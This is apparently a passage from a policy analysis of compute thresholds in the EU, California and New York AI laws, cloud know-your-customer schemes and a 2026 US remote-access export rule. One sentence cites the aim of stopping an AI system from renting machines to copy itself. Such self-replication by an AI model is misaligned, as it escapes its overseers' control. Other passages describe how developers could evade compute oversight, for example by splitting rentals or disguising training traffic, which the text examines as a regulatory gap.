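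The supercomputer precedent therefore applies well to orders of a few thousand chips. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, these could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months, but a run of 10^26 would take more than three years. Governments should assume that a determined buyer can get this many chips. The precedent is much weaker for the hundreds of thousands of accelerators at the largest American campuses, which no known smuggling operation has matched. The Megaspeed allegations concern 50,000 missing chips, a number between these two levels. If all of them went to a single datacenter in China, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under a month.

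These controls also cover only exports and certain foreign buyers. An American developer that buys 100,000 accelerators for its own datacenter in Texas doesn't need an export license, even if only a few companies could have supplied them.

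## Do training thresholds bind a developer that owns its datacenter?

Training thresholds do bind a developer that owns its datacenter. Export controls may not apply to a developer in Texas, but laws that regulate training apply to whoever trains the model. Owning the hardware doesn't exempt a developer from these laws, though it makes compliance harder to check.

### Three laws with a training threshold

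The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three main laws. The other two are the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
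|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main reports | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; technical documentation; serious incidents | Short report when a model comes out; incidents within 15 days | Short report when a model comes out; incidents within 72 hours |
| Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None | Public safety framework; regular summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus registration |
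| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services takes reports; the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

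Developers that released a model in Europe before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. New York is still building its AI oversight office, which made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened a registration portal on November 10, and a week later the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

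Neither state requires a developer to disclose its training compute. California's short report covers the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. New York's registration form adds business names, addresses, certain owners and contact people. A developer above 10^26 therefore reveals that it has crossed the threshold but not by how much, and a developer below it files nothing. Under the AI Act, a developer's technical documentation must state how much compute and time training took, and the AI Office can demand to see it.

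The revenue test creates a gap for young companies. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, buy a large cluster and train a model with more than 10^26 operations before it sold anything. In California it would have to publish the short report and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. SB 53's civil penalty also applies only to developers above the revenue threshold.

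### What goes into the total

California and New York count the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) or other material changes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count most of the compute used to generate synthetic data for the model, but exclude tests that only measure the model.

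Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run, 1 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data that it keeps private. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, 8 × 10^24. California's method adds the reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 9 × 10^24, far below the state's threshold. The European method also adds the synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 and puts the model under the strictest EU rules.

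The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. A developer can work from its chips and their running time, or it can start from the model itself. For a standard language model the second method is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model processed in training, and 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token. The developer's best estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

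SB 53 applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, so a developer can come under the law before it finishes training. A hospital that downloads a very large open-weight model and fine-tunes it is probably not covered, because someone else used most of the compute.

### The duty follows the developer

DWT explains that companies that only host, license or use a model are not frontier developers under New York law, and California defines the term the same way. When Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's chips in Indiana, the duties fall on Anthropic. They would still fall on Anthropic if it moved the work to its own site, and a financing company that owned the chips would have none. California's SB 1047 would also have put duties on compute providers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

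Location still affects which rules apply in some cases. A large developer must register in New York before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, even in part. If it trains a model in Texas and never offers it to New Yorkers, it may have no obligations under New York law. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, and it can exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. California's rules do cover internal use by large developers, which must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

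Governments that train models on their own supercomputers mostly fall outside these laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" as any of several private entities or "any other nongovernmental organization". The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### A report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP

A firm that sells a model in Europe, trained on its own cluster, might record 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its technical documentation. That much training would take about 2,900 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Another ten days, or utilization of about 44 percent, would bring the total to 10^25. The firm's report could also be honest but wrong, because with the 30 percent margin the true total could be 1.17 × 10^25.

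With no cloud company's bills to consult, an investigator would have to collect evidence from people who each know less.

The company that sold the chips knows roughly how many the firm has, but 2,900 H100s could perform about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, four times the reported total. Neither the chip count nor the electricity supplier's meter shows how much computation went into the model. If the firm publishes the model's weights, anyone can count the parameters but not the training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the reported total implies about 21.4 trillion tokens, while 10^25 FLOP would take 23.8 trillion. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to know the size of the training data to within about 10 percent.

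The firm's engineers are better witnesses to a violation. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations. In California, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs may not qualify, but the state's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer. CSIS found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act.

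The AI Office can demand documents from the firm, evaluate the model, request access to its source code and fine the firm for misleading answers. These powers are strong, but the office first needs a reason to doubt the firm's compute figure, and the training logs it would examine come from the firm. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its reach, for instance the number of businesses that use it. A false compute figure would not prevent this if the model was on the market for others to test.

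The equivalent case in California or New York is a firm that owns about 29,000 H100s and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, but treats it as a run of 9 × 10^25. The firm doesn't file, so it doesn't have to report the false figure to anyone, and the state would have to discover the model and prove that the firm should have filed. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but has no specific provision on false compute totals.

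California's legislators anticipated some of this. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy opponents, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Those auditors could have done this verification. Illinois kept mandatory audits in its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

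### The attempt to count private clusters

The US government once tried to collect information about large computing clusters, whoever owned them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, imposed two reporting duties. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and who held the model weights. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

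The order covered a cluster if its machines were in a single datacenter, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could together perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The network condition distinguished machines suited to a joint training run from unrelated servers in the same building. The threshold was ambiguous because the order did not specify how many bits the numbers in those operations had. With 8-bit numbers, about 50,000 H100s would have reached it instead of 100,000.

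At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The owner of 32,000 H100s could do the same run in 90 days and would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The firm with 2,900 chips would have been far below both thresholds.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. After a pilot survey, BIS proposed in September 2024 to make the reports routine. Companies would have told BIS every quarter about any large training run or cluster under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and specified that companies should calculate computing speed without sparsity. BIS estimated that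 at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

This was still self-reporting, but officials could have checked it more easily than a training total. BIS could have compared the reports with Nvidia's sales and asked about any large buyer that had not filed.

BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the proposal went no further. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* lists the EU, California and New York as regulating frontier model development and notes that the federal government does not. According to CSIS, the order's model threshold inspired the compute thresholds in state bills, but neither California nor New York adopted the cluster threshold.

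### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

The Trump administration wants to replace the state laws with a light national standard. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with laws he considered onerous. DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The order did not cancel them, and SB 53 applies except where federal law pre-empts it.

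In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would require audits of leading laboratories twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) identifies these laboratories by name (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind) rather than by a compute threshold. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

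Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does have a compute trigger. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, it would require developers to submit systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing program before release. Like the state laws, it would apply to a developer that uses its own hardware, and someone would still have to establish how many operations the training used.

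The White House and six companies chose a voluntary approach on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-step "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Published accounts of the accord mention no compute threshold, and it would hardly need one because it applies to the companies that signed it, however much compute they use.

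Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. The accord applies only to companies that signed it, but it covers some of the most important private datacenters because Google, Meta and xAI all train on chips owned by their own corporate groups. An auditor with access to their training logs could check the compute independently of the development team, as a cloud company does for a rented cluster. However, the companies choose the auditor, and its reports go to their own boards.

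### Self-reporting by large companies

Defenders of the current laws can argue that a large public company has little reason to lie about its compute. Google and Meta are widely known to be above the thresholds, and Meta, with a campus the size of Prometheus, could not credibly claim that it had never done a run of 10^26 FLOP. Such companies also have financial auditors, thousands of employees and shareholders who can sue. Anthropic's prospectus revealed more about its computing contracts than any AI law required. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

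This argument is good on whether the largest developers are covered, but weaker on whether their reports are accurate and complete. Securities law punishes statements that mislead investors about something important to them, and one model's exact compute total is rarely that important. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before a serious incident in 2026. That was a failure of safety practice rather than false reporting, but the public learned about it from leaked emails instead of a filing. California's legislature found that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient, which was one reason it made reporting mandatory.

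California's fines add little pressure. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX more than $1 million an hour for rented computing, so the state's maximum penalty for a violation is less than one hour's rent. The European maximum is far more serious, at $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended "trust but verify". Regulators can trust the largest companies about whether the law applies to them, and auditors can concentrate on whether their safety reports are true. A private company with a few thousand accelerators that reports total training compute just below 10^25 operations is harder to trust, because it faces less public scrutiny and has more to gain from reporting a slightly lower number.

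## What can cloud know-your-customer checks see, and what do they miss?

When a firm rents accelerators, the cloud company also has a record of the firm's compute use, because it bills for every hour. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed an oversight system based on those bills, modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow to catch money laundering.

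### From the first bill to refusal of service

The proposal starts with a threshold in total operations. A cloud company can estimate a customer's total from its own billing data:

total FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold as algorithms became more efficient, or raise it as defenses against AI misuse improved.

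Some customers would reach the threshold gradually, so the cloud company would keep a running total of each customer's compute and flag an account at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the identity checks, the company would end the customer's access. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer runs 32,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. The two warnings would come after about 46 and 73 days, and the customer would reach the threshold after 91. A customer running 220,000 H100s, roughly the number of GPUs at Colossus 1, would reach it in 13 days, less than three days after the second warning. But Egan and Heim expected cloud companies to know about most large jobs before they began, since a customer that wants thousands of accelerators has to negotiate with a sales team.

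For the identity check, the customer would supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors. Anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25 percent of it would have to give their date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. The cloud company would compare these details with government registers and ask for a general description of the planned work. The check would also confirm that a real legal entity was behind the account. One reason Egan and Heim give for this is to stop an AI system from renting machines to copy itself.

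The cloud company would then keep a record of every customer it granted or refused compute above the threshold, and report those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Signs of risk could include being on a sanctions list, having directors who also work for research institutions in a country of concern, transferring large amounts of data to such a country, using money of unclear origin, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need.

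Reporting a customer would not automatically end its service. Egan and Heim wanted export rules to forbid providing above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List without a license. Officials could also order a cloud company to suspend any customer that violated the scheme. But they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, arguing that a cloud company can cut off access at any moment, while nobody can take back an exported chip.

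Banking history suggests that such duties need enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Some split their cash across several accounts or days to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring.

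A developer could structure its computing in a similar way. If it rented 8,000 H100s from each of four cloud companies for 90 days, each company would record about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, too little even for the 50 percent warning, though the total would be about 10^26. For technical reasons, developers prefer to train on one well-connected cluster rather than split the work. To detect a split, the cloud companies would have to compare customer lists, which antitrust law may discourage competitors from doing. Egan and Heim recommended official guidance on what companies could share. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

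### Four roles for a cloud company

In 2024, Heim and colleagues included this scheme in a broader plan with four roles for cloud companies. They compared it to aviation, where governments require airlines to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

As a *securer*, the cloud company protects a model's parameters and training data from theft, and protects services that many people depend on from attack. As a *record keeper*, it records who used how much compute, so investigators can trace an incident to a person or company. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities and some of their statements, such as a developer's report that it stayed below a training threshold. As an *enforcer*, it refuses or withdraws compute when a customer breaks the rules, for example by running a model without a required license.

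Each role depends on the earlier ones. A company can't verify a training total without usage records, and it shouldn't cut off a customer based on a total it can't verify. The roles also differ in how much independence from the developer they need. A developer that owns its datacenter has a strong incentive to guard its own model against theft, but much less incentive to verify its own reports strictly or shut down its own training run.

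### Recognizing a training run without reading it

A cloud company can use billing records to calculate an upper limit on the size of a customer's job without looking at any of the customer's files. For example, a customer that rents 3,200 H100s for 90 days uses about 6.9 million chip-hours. This comes to about 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 100 percent, which no real job reaches.

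The type of cluster a customer orders is the next clue to how they will use it. Large-scale training needs fast links among all the chips, while a service that answers users' questions can run on many small groups of chips that exchange little data with one another. Egan and Heim point out that cloud companies already know how a customer's chips are connected, because the customer usually specifies it in the order.

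Network traffic and power use give further evidence of whether a customer is training a model or running inference. In a typical training run, each chip processes part of the data, exchanges results with the others, updates the model and starts again. Traffic inside the cluster comes in regular bursts, relatively little data leaves the building, and the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together. During inference, requests arrive from outside and answers go back out, and the load tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. The cloud company can measure these patterns at its network switches and power supplies.

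Some jobs are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, so training can look like inference. A customer could also disguise training by adding meaningless traffic or running it in irregular bursts. A classifier that does well in tests on ordinary customers could still fail when a customer is trying to fool it. Heim and colleagues listed resistance to evasion among the problems still to solve.

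Classifiers also raise false alarms, which is a good reason to check how much compute customers use before looking at the type of job. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, 20 of them training very large models, and its classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Checking every customer would produce about 500 false alarms. If the company first used its bills to select the 100 largest customers, and these included all 20, the classifier would produce only four.

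A bill also cannot show how much of the compute went into the finished model. Egan and Heim estimated that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run itself, because the developer also runs experiments and repeated attempts. A customer whose bill corresponds to 10^26 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This limits how much a cloud company could have helped in the case of the European firm that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the firm had rented its 2,900 H100s, ten more days of training would have added about 700,000 chip-hours to the bill, which an investigator could have compared with the firm's logs. There is no such bill because the firm owns the chips. Even with a bill, the firm could have said it spent the extra ten days on a failed experiment, and the bill alone would not have disproved that.

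### What US law requires

Washington has tried several times to put part of this scheme into law.

| Measure | What it would require | What it would leave voluntary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Cloud companies verify foreign customers and report certain work on large AI models | Detailed identity checks on American customers | Comment period ended April 2024; apparently never in force |
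| Remote Access Security Act | Licenses for remote access, if Commerce decides to demand them | Identity checks, unless Commerce adds them by regulation | Passed the House January 2026; pending in the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | No reports or identity checks | Reports of suspected misuse to Commerce | Referred to the House Judiciary Committee |

The 2024 proposal began with an executive order that President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, to keep foreign hackers from using American servers. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign account holders, including those who leased or subleased capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out the proposed rule.

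The proposal applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage, networks and similar resources. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that it covered any provider owned by a US person or operating on US territory. Each provider would have had to set up a customer identification program, make sure that its foreign resellers had one too, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal had no compute threshold for the identity checks, so even a foreign customer renting one small server would have faced them.

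The requirement to report AI training was based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identity checks were based on Trump's 2021 order, but the Commerce Department appears never to have made them binding. Two years after the proposal, members of Congress were still drafting bills to require the same checks.

The Remote Access Security Act addresses a different gap, which is that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports as of January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The act would let BIS require licenses for the use of controlled chips over a network and impose penalties for violations. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers access by a foreign person if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the access could pose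 a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Even negligent access would count, although the bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas datacenter. BIS could require a license for that rental. But the bill doesn't require KYC checks, and a license requirement for certain customers is of little use if the cloud company doesn't know who its customers are. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that closing this route also requires KYC controls at cloud companies.

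The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate passage as pending, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no action after January 13. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025). BIS has since restricted the supply of chips to datacenters that serve Chinese companies remotely, as Morrison Foerster describes.

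The Cloud Security Act is weaker than the draft that came before it, which Representative Josh Gottheimer prepared in January 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write KYC regulations. Cloud companies would have had to verify foreign customers and notify intelligence agencies if one had links to certain foreign entities. The department would have had to ban any such customer it found using the service for malicious cyber activity.

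The bill that Gottheimer introduced in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), would permit companies to report suspicious customers but not require them to. Its stated purpose is to create exceptions for notifications to the government. The Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that current law generally forbids cloud companies to disclose customers' content or records to the government. A company that reports a suspicious customer therefore takes a legal risk, which the bill would remove.

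Some descriptions of the June bill are misleading. John Moolenaar, its cosponsor, says in the same statement that it will require companies to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also describes it as imposing KYC rules. Those descriptions fit the January draft, but not the June bill's official purpose or Gottheimer's explanation of it. Under a voluntary system, a cloud company must still decide whether to report a customer that may be paying it millions of dollars a month.

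### The scheme applied to five arrangements

How much a compulsory scheme would reveal depends on how the user gets its chips.

| Arrangement | User's identity | Chip count | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental | The cloud company, after checks | The cloud company | The customer in full; the cloud company can infer type and size |
| Whole cluster leased to one tenant | The lessor | The lessor | The tenant in full; the lessor may have only power and network readings |
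| Colocation | The landlord knows who rents the space | The owner and its chip supplier; the landlord can estimate from power use | The owner |
| Developer's own datacenter | The developer and its chip supplier | The developer and its chip supplier | The developer |
| Resold capacity | The reseller | The cloud company for the total; the reseller for each customer | The users in full; the cloud company may see a mixture of jobs |

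Egan and Heim designed their scheme for ordinary cloud rental. It works best there because the cloud company has the customer's documents, counts the customer's chip-hours and can switch off the machines.

The identity check adds little when one tenant leases a whole cluster, as Anthropic does with SpaceX's Colossus 1, because the lessor already knows who the tenant is. The useful parts of the scheme are the usage records and the government's power to order a suspension. Such an order would help a lessor that is reluctant to lose its only tenant, because the government would make the decision. The lessor could calculate the most compute the tenant might have used, but would need the tenant's cooperation to learn how much went into one model.

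A colocation landlord probably would not count as a compute provider under either the 2023 scheme or the 2024 proposal. Lawmakers could require it to check who its tenants are, and it could roughly estimate how many chips they have from their power use. But the estimate depends on knowing the chip model, since newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity.

Egan and Heim suggested that the duties could extend to developers that own their hardware. Large technology companies could monitor and keep records of their internal AI computing if their machines could exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim also left open the possibility of duties on companies that supply the hardware. They did not work out the details, and they thought the president would probably need to issue a new executive order to create the authority.

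In a developer's own datacenter, the scheme would have no independent cloud provider to observe the developer's computing, and the developer would be responsible for refusing service to itself. The developer could still count and report its chip-hours, and the government could compare them with the supplier's sales records. Those records would not show whether the developer had since sold some of the chips.

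Resale also hides users. Suppose a reseller rents 10,000 H100s and divides them equally among 50 customers. At 40 percent utilization, the reseller's account would reach 10^26 FLOP after about ten months, although each customer would have used only 2 × 10^24. If one customer took all 10,000 chips, the reseller's bill would look the same. The cloud company might notice one large job instead of 50 small ones, but it would not know which customer was running it. Egan and Heim therefore wanted cloud companies to investigate subleases, and the 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to identify their customers.

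The proposal would have missed some foreign datacenters. If a Malaysian company bought American chips, installed them in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese developer, no US provider would be involved. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that rental because its authority is tied to the controlled chips, but BIS would still have to find out about it.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

Privacy is a selling point for cloud companies, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only the type of chip, the hours of use and similar information that the cloud company already has. This is a good answer on trade secrets, but it does less for the directors and owners, who would have to hand over their home addresses and identity numbers. Greater privacy also makes the regulator's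 job harder, because a cloud company that cannot inspect a customer's work has trouble verifying what the customer says it is for. Both groups of researchers hope for technical methods that would let a customer prove facts about its computing without revealing the data, but these methods needed further research when they wrote.

Experience in banking suggests that customer checks could be expensive. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost much less, because it would cover only a few customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars, at a few large companies. It would stay that narrow only if the compute threshold rose as training runs grew. This reasoning does not apply to the 2024 proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size. Egan and Heim suggested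 a compromise, with light checks for all foreign customers and thorough ones only above the compute threshold. In ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*, a technology consultant also raised the concern that the 2024 proposal could have unintended effects on the cloud market.

Shell companies are harder to deal with. Huawei used them to buy from TSMC, which had far fewer customers to check than a cloud company has. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. They also proposed that government investigators do their own spot checks. Such checks are more realistic for AI than for banking, because very few customers need tens of thousands of accelerators. An unknown company that asked for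 that many would attract attention, though a shell company that asked for 3,000 would attract less.

Strict checks could also drive customers away from American clouds. Egan and Heim worried that the customers who cared most about privacy would move to countries with weaker rules, and they wanted the United States to persuade its allies to adopt similar checks. Some customers might buy their own machines instead. The checks probably have little effect on where the largest developers get their computing. Anthropic is moving toward dedicated sites for cost and control, while KYC rules for American clouds are still mostly proposals. A company that publishes its computing contracts in a prospectus also has little reason to avoid an identity check.

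Know-your-customer duties on cloud companies could push developers to buy chips instead of renting them, especially developers that want to conceal a training run of around 10^25 FLOP, because many companies could buy the few thousand chips needed. Extending the duties to owners and chip suppliers, as Egan and Heim suggested, would make buying a less attractive way to avoid them. If the United States stops Chinese customers from renting advanced chips, some may apply to buy H200s under the 2026 licensing policy instead, and no American cloud company could switch those chips off.

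## What does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 change?

Congress has not given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over rented computing, but BIS already decides who may receive American chips abroad. It used that power in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule aimed at foreign datacenters that rent computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026, and BIS can revise it after public comment.

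The rule narrows a position that BIS had held since a January 2009 advisory opinion: that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Megaspeed is suspected of selling such access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier.

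Following Executive Order 14434, BIS uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in the rule. The "SI semiconductors" the rule covers are accelerators such as the H100, not chips for a future superhuman system.

### Which shipments need a license

A company needs a license to supply covered chips if it knows they will go to a datacenter providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a company it owns in Singapore. BIS will review applications case by case.

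The official text covers datacenters "wherever located", and its main target is a datacenter in a third country with customers in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restriction as applying to datacenters in the embargoed countries themselves.

The license requirement applies to supplying or transferring the chips, so the common description of the rule as treating remote access as an export is also too broad. That description appears in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

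The license requirement still applies when a chip is installed in a foreign product. US export rules often exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers cannot use that exemption here if they know of a prohibited use. A server assembled in Taiwan around a covered American chip would then need the same license as the chip.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller that never asks about a datacenter's customers therefore takes a legal risk. BIS also expects exporters and datacenters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

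The seller's knowledge matters at the time of the sale. If a datacenter takes on a large Chinese customer later, its owner or operator has to obtain the license. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and then leases 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The lease would provide about 15.8 million aggregate TPP, so the Malaysian company would need a license, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. This duty continues after delivery, as the safeguard plans for supercomputers did in the 1990s, but it can also bind an owner who never signed an agreement with the US government.

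Datacenters that already provided this much compute to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". They need the license by then, not just a pending application, so a slow review could interrupt a service that BIS would eventually have approved. Shipments already on their way on November 19 have a shorter grace period, until December 21, 2026.

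The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. However, if a Chinese customer rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations, the operator has to find out whether the customer is using some of them to train language models, perhaps from network and power readings alone.

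### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them stay just under the threshold and one more exceeds it. The conversion from aggregate TPP to training compute is

total FLOP = aggregate TPP ÷ bit length × 10^12 × utilization × seconds

At 16 bits, 12,000,000 aggregate TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, a 90-day run then gives

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

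This is less than a quarter of the European training threshold and about one forty-third of the threshold in California and New York.

| Training threshold | Time needed with 12 million aggregate TPP | Aggregate TPP needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 13 months | 51 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | More than 10 years | 514 million |

The result depends on the bit length of the numbers used in training. TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, but a training threshold counts each as one operation. With the same aggregate TPP, a customer that trained entirely with 8-bit numbers could therefore perform about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

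Although 12 million TPP is far too little for a frontier training run, it is enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster at the threshold could perform in about four months.

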